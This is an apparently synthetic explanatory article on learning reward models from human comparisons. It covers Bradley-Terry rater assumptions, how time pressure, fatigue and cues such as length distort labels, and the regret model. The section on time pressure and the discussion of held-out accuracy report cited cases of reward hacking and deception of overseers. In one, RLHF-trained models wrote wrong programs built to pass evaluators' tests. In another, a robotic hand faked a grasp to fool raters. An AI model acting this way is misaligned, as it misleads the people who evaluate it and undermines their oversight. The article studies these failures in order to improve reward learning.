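# Modelling effort-limited human raters when learning rewards from comparisons

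## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what Bradley-Terry assumes about raters

Reward learning from comparisons is a way to give an AI system a goal that nobody can write down precisely. In each comparison, a person, called the rater, picks the better of two things the system has produced, such as two answers to a question or two short clips of a simulated robot. The recorded choice is the comparison's label. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, which gives each option a number so that the numbers predict which option raters pick. They train the system on those numbers instead of a hand-written score. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

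Raters make mistakes and disagree with each other, so no set of rewards fits every comparison. Learning a reward therefore requires an assumption about how often raters pick the worse option. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of a mistake depends only on the difference in reward between the two options. Real raters also make mistakes because they are tired or rushed, or because a flaw appears late in a long text. Researchers have proposed several alternative rater models that account for limited effort, but it is still unclear whether these produce more accurate reward models.

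### From labels to a reward model

Comparisons are most useful where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot specify it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of training a robot to scramble an egg, where a simple formula over the robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. They found that in some domains comparisons were easier for people to give than absolute scores, and just as informative. Language models pose a different problem, because a model trained only to predict text tends to reproduce whatever its training text contained, including harmful speech. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes annotators' judgements as the means of shaping such a model's behaviour further.

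*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, and optimising the system against that model. Developers often repeat these three steps in a loop.

Comparisons can be collected very quickly. Christiano and colleagues had contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then watch pairs of clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The contractors marked one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. An average answer took three to five seconds, and a whole experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Raters of chatbot answers have more to read, and often give a graded verdict, for instance on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".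 Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the grade to a plain A or B before training. This discards the rater's stated strength of preference, which must then be inferred during fitting from the pattern of choices.

The fit itself uses maximum likelihood: it looks for the reward model under which the labels that raters actually gave would have been most probable. In practice this means minimising the cross-entropy loss,

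loss = − Σ log P(chosen option over rejected option),

where the sum runs over all comparisons and P is the probability that the reward model implies for the rater's choice. A label that the reward model made likely adds little to the loss, and a label it made unlikely adds a lot. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side and dropped the pairs that raters could not compare.

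Once they have a reward model, developers use reinforcement learning to train the system to produce high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original system. A simpler option is to generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the labels. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, shows that the loss in direct preference optimisation still contains the Bradley-Terry formula, so any errors in how the formula models raters carry over.

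Human raters no longer supply all the labels. In the November 2026 version of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, against less than a cent for a label from a language model, and advises newcomers to try AI labels first. He also reports that AI labels have not fully replaced human ones, and that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some studies get the best results by sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a language model. The mix used for the latest models is not public. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. If so, the remaining human raters increasingly get the comparisons that take the most effort to judge, where a model of their effort would matter most.

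### The Bradley-Terry formula

The formula is older than machine learning. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper by Zermelo on chess; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and gave it their name. Each option has a positive strength s, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of the combined strength, s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Reward modellers work with the logarithm of strength and call it reward, r. The formula then becomes

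P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap. Equivalently, under Bradley-Terry the reward gap equals the log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B.

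Luce derived the same model in 1959 from an axiom about choice. The axiom says that removing any options from a menu must not change the relative chances of choosing those that remain. Anyone who obeys it chooses as if each option had a fixed strength, and with two options the result is Bradley-Terry.

A third route to Bradley-Terry describes raters more directly. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) assume that every answer has a fixed true value, and that each annotator perceives that value with some personal error and picks whichever answer seems higher. If the difference between the two errors follows the same standard logistic distribution for every pair, the result is Bradley-Terry. If the difference is normally distributed instead, the result is a model that the psychologist Thurstone published in 1927. Hamilton and colleagues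 note that the two models usually produce very similar fits. The choice between logistic and normal therefore matters much less than the assumption that the same distribution applies to every pair.

Researchers often add one more number, a sensitivity β (beta) that multiplies the reward gap:

log odds of A over B = β × (r(A) − r(B)).

Papers on AI alignment call the model Boltzmann rationality and β the rationality parameter. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the person chooses at random when β is zero and always chooses the better option in the limit as β grows to infinity.

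When β = 1, a rater picks the better option with probability 0.73 if the reward gap is 1 and 0.88 if the gap is 2. The table also shows how much one label contributes to the loss.

| Reward gap | Probability of picking the better option | Loss if the rater picks the better option | Loss if the rater picks the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
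| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.01 |

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means working backwards from raters' choices to the reward gap between options. If 73 of 100 raters choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is log(73/27), or about 1. If the same raters hurry and only 60 choose A, the best-fitting gap drops to 0.41, although the options have not changed. The size of the gap is inferred only from how much raters disagree, so anything else that causes disagreement also changes the estimate.

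A rater with sensitivity β = 2 and a reward gap of 1 gives the same choice probabilities as a rater with β = 1 and a gap of 2, so β and the scale of the rewards are not separately identifiable from labels alone. Standard practice is to set β to 1 and let the scale of the learned rewards account for the difference. This is harmless as long as β is the same across the whole dataset, because all the gaps are then scaled by the same factor.

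Reward modelling also depends more on the formula than a sports league does. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a public chatbot arena that compared 130 language models 1.7 million times. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so nobody observes what share of raters prefer it. The neural network has to pool evidence across similar answers, and there are few repeated measurements to correct a wrong assumption about raters.

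### Four assumptions, and the effort limits that break them

A slightly longer equation makes the assumptions visible:

log odds of A over B = β × (r(A) − r(B)) + η.

Here η (eta) is a default term for every influence on the choice other than reward. Bradley-Terry fixes β at a single constant and sets η to zero.

The first assumption, that errors depend only on the reward gap, leaves out the effort of checking. Two pairs of answers can have the same gap in quality, but in one pair the gap shows in the opening sentence, while in the other it comes from a wrong figure deep in the text. A rater with two minutes will judge the first pair well and the second hardly better than chance. There is good reason to think that checking takes a lot of effort. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators of machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with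 unlimited time.

Bradley-Terry also assumes that every rater has the same sensitivity in every comparison. Fatigue would violate this assumption, and so would ordinary differences in care. Casper and colleagues point out that employers often pay evaluators per example, which rewards those who cut corners. *Users as Annotators* (2025), a proposal for learning from the choices of ordinary chatbot users, addresses the same problem by having users compare answers from a stronger and a weaker language model. It expects attentive users to favour the stronger model more often, while casual users may split evenly. It uses the strength of this preference to estimate each user's attentiveness, and trains only on the labels of attentive users. However, low agreement can also reflect honest differences in what people value, which must explain some of the disagreement in three well-known language-model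 projects. Casper and colleagues report agreement rates of 63% to 77% for these projects, measured between annotators or between annotators and researchers.

Setting η to zero means that only reward affects the choice. But a rater short of time will judge by features that are easy to see, such as length, layout and a confident opening. Lambert lists several such biases in preference data: raters give too much weight to the beginning of an answer, and they favour longer answers, certain formatting and flattery of the user. These biases are hard to reconcile with his rule of thumb that human labels are low in bias. A small bias is enough to reverse a preference. Suppose the longer of two answers is worse by half a unit of reward, but its length adds 1 to its log odds of being chosen. Its log odds are then 0.5, and raters choose it 62% of the time. Fitting Bradley-Terry to those labels gives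 the longer answer a reward half a unit higher than the shorter one. More labels increase confidence in this wrong estimate, because the raters all share the same bias.

The last assumption is that log odds add up along chains of comparisons. If the log odds of choosing A over B are 1, and those of choosing B over C are also 1, then the log odds of choosing A over C must be 2. In probabilities, if raters choose A over B and B over C 73% of the time, they must choose A over C 88% of the time. Hamilton and colleagues show, following Good's work of 1955, that this condition is enough to derive the Bradley-Terry model. Raters who save effort can violate it by judging different pairs on different features, such as length when two answers differ plainly in length and accuracy when they do not. Carelessness violates it too. Christiano and colleagues modified the Bradley-Terry formula so that the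 rater answers at random 10% of the time, on the grounds that people keep making some errors however large the reward gap becomes. Under that rule, a reward gap of 2 gives log odds of 1.68. Two such steps should add up to 3.36, but a gap of 4 gives only 2.65.

The adjustment reduces the effect of careless clicks on the fit. Under the pure formula, one careless click on a pair with a gap of 5 adds 5.01 to the loss, as much as 16 correct labels on pairs with a gap of 1, and the fit will distort other rewards to reduce it. With the 10% allowance, the same click adds 2.88. But because the allowance is the same for every rater and every pair, it handles stray clicks without accounting for pairs that are hard to check.

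Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, because its job is to identify the good one, so distortions that preserve the order do no harm. By this argument, rater haste that shrinks every reward gap by the same factor is tolerable, but a bias towards longer answers is not, because it changes the order. The argument works best when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several outputs. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model is more demanding. Rawat gives the ideal result of such training: each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(reward / penalty weight), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With a penalty weight of 1, a one-unit lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 2.7, and a two-unit lead multiplies them by 7.4. The size of the gaps therefore matters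 as well as the order, and uneven distortion would make training favour some answers too strongly and others too weakly.

### Resource-rational raters

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to fixing the rater model with a list of known human biases, because the list would depend on what psychologists happen to have found so far. They also object to learning the biases from data alongside the rewards, citing a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann. Without some restriction on what errors people make, the same behaviour fits a sensible person with sensible goals and an anti-rational person with the opposite goals equally well, and a preference for simpler explanations is not enough to choose between them.

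They recommend restricting the possible explanations by assuming that people are resource-rational, which means that they make the best use of limited time, attention and computation, taking into account the benefit of using less of each. Skimming a long answer is sensible, for example, when careful reading would take ten minutes and seldom change the verdict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give examples from psychology. People overweight extreme events because they think through only a few possibilities and sample the important ones, and they fall back on habit because they do not have time to plan. If raters are resource-rational, their errors are partly predictable. Errors should be more common where checking takes a lot of effort and little seems to depend on the answer, and a choice made after long thought should count for more than a quick one. Bradley-Terry can be compatible with this idea,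 since one can derive its logistic formula from a chooser who weighs the benefit of a better choice against the attention it requires. Resource-rationality is still a hypothesis about paid annotators rather than an established fact. It rules out enough explanations to make learning possible, but a rater who clicks at random to finish a shift may also be making excellent use of limited effort, by a standard unrelated to the quality of the answers.

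### Two meanings of "accurate"

A developer wants to learn a rater's deliberative reward, which is the value the rater would assign to an option after taking in all the relevant information and judging it by the intended criterion. This resembles the target that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe when they tie preferences to how people would act if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. Their paper also gives a reason for caution, since someone who must choose between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may have no settled ranking, however long they think. The idea of a considered verdict is easier to defend for the narrower questions that raters usually face, such as which summary gets the facts right.

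Predicting a rater's next label accurately differs from recovering deliberative reward whenever raters err systematically. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always see that an action of type A is worth 1, but they recognise that an action of type B is worth 10 in only 40% of cases. In the other 60%, they overlook its benefits and judge it worth nothing. Raters therefore prefer A in 60% of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. That reward model predicts 60% of new labels correctly. A model that ranked B higher would predict only 40% correctly, but it would be right about which action is worth more. A developer who chose between the two models by their accuracy on held-out labels, as is common, would choose the wrong one.

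Casper and colleagues also describe a robotics case in which raters watched flat images of a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, because from that angle the raters could not tell this from a real grasp. A reward model that gave this behaviour a high reward was predicting its raters well. These raters could not see depth, but Casper and colleagues add that limited time or attention can have the same effect when all the information is on the screen.

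Even when the correct ordering is known, the share of comparisons that a reward model gets right is an incomplete measure of its quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) treats one reward model as the truth and trains systems against imperfect stand-ins for it. Stand-ins with similar accuracy led to clearly different amounts of over-optimisation, in which further training keeps raising the stand-in's score while the true reward falls behind. Training favours outputs that the reward model overrates, and average accuracy on ordinary comparisons is a poor measure of how large the worst of these errors are.

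It is also much harder to measure how well a model recovers deliberative reward than how well it predicts labels. Casper and colleagues note that developers usually test a reward model indirectly, by training a system on it and asking people to judge the results, so the test shares the training data's blind spots. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using Atari games and simulated robots, which have built-in scores that the experimenters could hide from the learner and check afterwards. Chatbot answers have no such score, and the nearest substitute is the judgement of a rater with more time and better information, which costs more per comparison than the labels being checked.

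## How time pressure, fatigue and shallow evaluation change ratings

Three limits on effort can make a rater's label disagree with deliberative reward. Time pressure reduces the evidence that a rater gathers on each comparison. Fatigue changes a rater's judgment over a session, so it may be worse on the hundredth comparison than on the first. In shallow evaluation, the rater replaces the intended criterion with a cue that is easier to check, such as length, fluency or a confident tone. These limits often occur together because a tired rater may hurry and a hurried rater may judge by length. They are still distinct, since a rater with plenty of time can judge by length, and a rushed rater can look for factual errors but run out of time before finding one.

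The effect of rater errors on a reward model depends on their form. In the log-odds equation, random error lowers the sensitivity β, while a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, appears in the default term η. Drift is a change in β or η over time.

Collecting more labels per comparison removes only random error. If each rater independently picks the worse option 35% of the time, a majority of five raters is wrong 24% of the time, and a majority of 25 is wrong only 6% of the time. But if a shared bias makes each rater pick the worse option 65% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 76% of the time, and a majority of 25 is wrong 94% of the time. Averaging also doesn't remove drift when raters tire on similar schedules. If a third of each rater's labels come from late in a session, so do a third of the labels being averaged. Even when the error is random, averaging recovers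 only the order of the options, because haste shrinks the fitted reward gap regardless of the number of raters.

### Time pressure

Raters spend from a few seconds to several minutes on a comparison. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), where 21 evaluators each judged 100 items for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness, the median judgement took 47 to 48 seconds. Explaining their reasoning aloud afterwards took them four to six times as long. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large reward-modelling project, took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where the questions were deliberately hard and both answers were long, a plain A-or-B choice took 419 seconds on average.

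Ten seconds is enough to compare two answers when one is plainly broken, so short times alone don't prove that raters were rushed. Fast answers that carry no information are a better sign that evidence was lost. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) asked judges which of two documents a human had written. The fastest quarter of answers, all under 10.6 seconds, split almost evenly between the two groups of documents in the study, while slower judges leaned towards one group. That pattern fits a low β, which means near-random choices. But the judges set their own pace, and those who hurried may have been careless in other ways.

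*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) avoids this problem because the experimenters controlled the time. Participants with enough time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources than those without it. But extra time did not guarantee careful checking. Among participants with enough time, those who had a language model available throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, against 44.3% for those who had none, a difference the paper treats with caution. The task also differed from choosing the better of two answers.

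Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how time-limited evaluators fare once a language model has learned from human approval. In the question-answering task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. They had the model's answer, its supporting argument, and a reference passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take roughly a quarter of an hour to read. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both tasks had an answer key. The key for the questions came from several people who had read the passages without a time limit, so it comes close to measuring deliberative reward directly.

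| Task, and the reward used in training | Time limit | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model fitted to judgements on this task | 3 minutes | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions; reward model fitted to general chatbot comparisons | 3 minutes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs; reward for passing two simple tests | 10 minutes | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

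Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs became hardly any more correct. The error rates before training are what one would expect from people who could read only part of the passage, and much of that error may well have been random. Random error alone cannot explain the 58.5% error rate after training, because someone guessing between two answers is wrong only half the time. Evaluators who are wrong more often than that are relying on something misleading, so adding more evaluators of the same kind would make the verdict on a typical output worse.

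The programming task shows how this pull can arise. In a pilot study, evaluators checked a program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark, as a stand-in for human approval. The evaluators' habits did not change, but the trained model had learned to write incorrect programs that passed every test they thought of. Its code was also more tangled, which made faults harder to find by reading.

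The experiment does not show that the time limit caused all of these effects, because Wen and colleagues never varied it. The reward model behind the first row of the table learned from evaluators who had no time limit, and training on it still produced more convincing wrong answers. The time-limited evaluators also kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). The language models were small and are now old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

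A direct test would give raters the same comparisons under different, randomly assigned time limits. None of these studies did this for preference labels. Some recorded how long raters took, but the raters chose how much effort to spend. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on effort in preference annotation. It randomly assigned raters to read pairs of chatbot answers or hear them spoken. Listeners had to play each answer to the end before rating it, whereas readers could skim. Listening trials took 136 seconds on average and reading trials took 79. Both groups gave longer answers higher scores, but the estimated effect of length on the 100-point scale was 4.9 among readers and 3.5 among listeners. Forcing people to take in the whole answer may therefore reduce the effect of length on their ratings. But the difference between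 the groups was barely significant, and hearing a voice differs from reading in many ways besides effort.

### Cheap cues: length, format and confidence

Raters skim the answers they compare. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three raters from a pool of 300 judged each pair. The words they skipped clustered near the ends of answers, and they skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected, compared with 15.6 in the one they chose.

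De Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed with each other had covered about as much of the text as raters who agreed, and they take this as a sign that skimming need not harm the labels. But agreement is a weak test of label quality, because three raters who all skip the last paragraph will all miss an error in it and can still agree. More effort also did not always go with more agreement. Re-reading an answer was more common among raters who agreed, but switching between the two answers and reading slowly were more common among those who disagreed. Pairs of answers that are close in quality probably cause both the extra effort and the disagreement.

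The clearest measurement of a length effect comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which recruited practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written to three standards, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The lawyers could spend up to 20 minutes on a comparison but took a median of 1.92 minutes. They usually preferred the document with the higher intended quality, but that document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers rejudge 300 of their earlier pairs, with the weaker document replaced by a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers now preferred the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

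We can separate β × reward gap from η using these two figures if we assume that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the pair changed. The log odds of choosing the excellent document were 0.86 when it was longer and −0.25 when it was shorter. Half the sum, 0.30, is due to quality, and half the difference, 0.56, is due to length. Yang and colleagues do a similar calculation in percentage points and also attribute about two-thirds of the original preference to length. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the labels from when the excellent document was shorter would reverse the intended order.

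It is harder to say how much of the 0.56 is a mistake. A longer legal analysis may cover more of the cases that matter, and the rewritten documents may have improved in ways other than length. The confidence interval for the drop of 27 percentage points is also wide, running from 11 to 41. Still, the original data suggests that lawyers used length as a shortcut. They preferred the better document about as often when it was only slightly longer (64.0% in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in word count) as when it was much longer (65.7% in the quarter with the largest). If they were crediting the additional analysis, a bigger difference in length should count for more. A rater who just notices which document is longer would produce the flat pattern.

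Not every dataset shows an effect of this size. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the answers raters chose were only slightly longer on average than those they rejected, and that politeness markers were almost equally common in both. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones, and that raters reward agreement with the user's beliefs. These findings are compatible because a dataset's average includes many pairs in which quality is obvious and length hardly matters, while even a small bias towards length can reverse the order of close pairs.

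Reward models pick up cues that a person can see at a glance. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, the number of paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks among the features that can raise a reward model's score. Length can now lower a score as well as raise it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length (roughly 170 to 180 words), then with a correct answer padded to 477 words. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, trained on data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length, penalised them, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

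The correction removes too much because length is partly a sign of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two common ways of removing the link between length and reward also lowered the models' accuracy in predicting preferences, and more than doubled their failures on questions where raters favour the longer answer. In the equation, subtracting everything that correlates with length removes some of the reward gap along with η.

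The preference for confident wording is more persistent. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer prefaced with an admission of uncertainty. When the correct answer began with such an admission, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The experiment cannot show how much of this came from human raters, because a reward model also inherits biases from its base language model and from any AI-written labels. But the result is what one would expect if raters who cannot check a claim judge it by how sure it sounds.

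Random errors by raters can also lead to a length bias when a reward model is fitted. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public set of comparisons after reversing a random share of the labels. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 when half the labels were reversed, which left them with no information about quality. Developers who check only accuracy on ordinary comparisons could miss this problem in its earlier stages. For the smaller of Wu's two reward models, reversing 16% of labels halved the average gap in reward between chosen and rejected answers, yet accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% reversed. Collecting more labels per comparison would help, because the raters' original errors favour neither answer.

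In another of Wu's experiments, 50 raters chose between two chatbot answers and then had to justify their choice. In 200 cases the screen showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they missed 91% of these swaps. Shallow reading could explain this, but poor memory for one's own choices may be enough, since people miss swaps almost as often with photographs of faces they have just picked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels may express no real preference.

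### Fatigue and drift

Evidence that raters get worse as they go on is weaker than most people would guess. The most detailed recent study, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), followed three students, all native speakers of Setswana, as they labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets over roughly ten weeks. Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.92 in the first batch and 0.60 in the last.

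Runs of identical labels grew longer over the same period, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. Long runs can mean that a rater is clicking without reading. The increase was consistent for two of the three students, who also produced more runs of five or more identical labels from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement dropped most sharply. If the students were repeating their last answer out of habit, the error is a bias towards the previous label that grows with time, so it belongs under both η and drift.

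Hurrying does not explain the decline in agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but most of that drop came between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high. The tweets that caused disagreement were also labelled no faster than the rest.

Scheduling, rather than fatigue, could plausibly explain the fall in agreement. The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, so the students spread their work over more days and may have applied slightly different standards on different days. Kappa of 0.98 is also surprisingly high for a task in which negative and neutral tweets are hard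 to tell apart, possibly because the students sometimes worked side by side and talked. With three people and no control over the schedule, Abdulmumin and colleagues cannot separate these explanations. They also studied labels for single tweets, so the result applies to comparisons only by analogy.

Studies of pairwise judgement over a single session have found little clear evidence of fatigue. Each of the 94 raters in the study by Broukhim and colleagues judged 20 pairs, and they got faster as they went, especially at reading. Their scores did not drift up or down, from which Broukhim and colleagues infer that raters became more efficient rather than less careful. But stable scores don't establish this, because a rater who stopped reading halfway and kept the slider near its usual position would also have a stable average. *Can Humans Detect AI?* divided each judge's session into thirds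 and found no clear change in performance. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that the quality of preference labels fell with every hour of work, and fell fastest for simple A-or-B labels, but it had only five annotators per method, too few to distinguish the effect of the method from differences between people. Twenty pairs is also a short session for paid annotation, so fatigue that sets in after several hours would not show up in most of these studies.

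In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider slower changes in raters. They propose that sustained strain, such as from reading distressing material under precarious working conditions, could make raters favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. The paper presents this hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but does not measure any effect in preference labels. Most of the evidence it cites on working conditions comes from content moderation.

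If strain pushes raters' choices in a consistent direction, averaging over more raters won't remove the shift. Suppose that 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more consoling answer. The average probability of choosing that answer then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points. For a pair that raters would otherwise split evenly, the consoling answer is now chosen 53% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives it a reward 0.12 higher than the other answer's. Reinforcement learning can magnify this gap. With a penalty weight of 0.1 on straying from the original model, it multiplies the consoling answer's odds by 3.3.

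Shared working conditions would make the shift harder to detect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the labels of people in the same group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The shift stays the same size, but the estimate of it becomes much less precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

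The proposed audit checks whether raters' preferences change with time on the job or with recent exposure to distressing prompts, after controlling for changes in topic, model version and instructions. If they remain stable, the hypothesis loses support. The most direct test is whether each rater's preference for unconditional support grows with cumulative exposure. This requires records that follow individual raters over time, which the companies that collect preference data rarely release.

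## The regret model: raters who judge decisions, not only outcomes

The sensitivity β and the default term η describe how reliably a rater responds to a reward gap, but not how the rater works out the reward of each option. Working out the reward is harder for clips of behaviour than for finished answers, because a clip usually stops before the task is over. Suppose a robot earns reward only when it lifts a cup. It earns nothing in a clip where it reaches for the cup or in one where it turns away, but most people would prefer to see it reach.

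Developers usually assume that raters add up the reward earned within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that raters instead judge how far the agent's choices fall short of the best available ones. Their model replaces summed reward with this shortfall in the Bradley-Terry formula and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

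### Partial return and regret

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of states and actions. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as a van's position on a map. An action, such as driving one square north, leads to a new state and earns a reward r, which may be negative. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

Three quantities describe how good a position or a choice is:

- V*(s), the optimal value of a state, is the total future reward an agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible.
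- Q*(s, a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards.
- A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is the optimal advantage of the action. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

A segment is a short stretch of behaviour, and its partial return is the sum of the rewards received within it. The usual rater model is Bradley-Terry with partial return in the place of reward:

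P(A over B) = logistic(partial return of A − partial return of B).

For tasks in which every action has a certain result, Knox and colleagues define the regret of a segment as

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)).

The bracket contains what the agent has collected plus the most it can still get. Regret is the shortfall compared with what was possible at the start. Lower regret is better, so the choice probability becomes

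P(A over B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A).

The main example is a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Suppose the agent starts five steps from the goal, so V*(start) is −5. In the first segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that raters will split evenly. The first segment ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that raters will choose the first segment with probability logistic(4), or about 0.98.

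The worse segment can even have the higher partial return. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall, ending just before the crash, and another in which a car escapes such a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape has been penalised so far, so the car about to crash has the higher partial return.

When outcomes depend on chance, the formula above mixes luck with the quality of the decision. For example, buying a lottery ticket that happens to win is a poor decision with a high return. For such tasks, Knox and colleagues define regret as the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps of the segment, which is the negated sum of optimal advantages. Because Q* averages over an action's possible outcomes, buying a winning ticket and buying a losing one have the same regret. The two definitions agree when nothing is random. Knox and colleagues suspect that people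 can judge either the decision or the result, depending on their training and how the question is presented in the interface.

### What unlimited labels would reveal

Knox and colleagues call a rater model identifiable if unlimited labels from raters who follow it are enough to determine which policies are optimal, even if they don't determine the exact rewards.

Regret passes this test. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the optimal segments are exactly those at the top of the raters' ranking. These segments identify the best action in each state. Any other reward function that fits the labels perfectly must put the same segments at the top, so it has the same optimal policies. The proof requires only that raters choose the lower-regret segment more than half the time, so it also holds for raters who never make mistakes.

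Partial return can fail even with perfect raters. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Raters who judge by partial return give the same labels in both cases, because they rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing. Raters who judge by regret favour the gamble when the prize is 11, whether or not it paid off, and the safe action when the prize is 9.

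Logistic noise helps partial return here because the size of a reward affects how often raters make mistakes, but those mistakes give little evidence about the size. With β = 1, raters would choose the safe outcome over the win about 17 times in a million if the prize were 11, and about 123 times in a million if it were 9. One careless click per thousand comparisons would hide this difference. Knox and colleagues object in principle to a method that works only if human error takes one exact mathematical form, and raters' limited effort is a good reason to expect that it does not.

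They also simulated gambles of this kind, with each model learning from 3,000 labels it had generated. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in all ten grids under each of four reward settings. The partial return model failed in all ten grids under one of these settings when the labels were noisy, and under two when they were noiseless.

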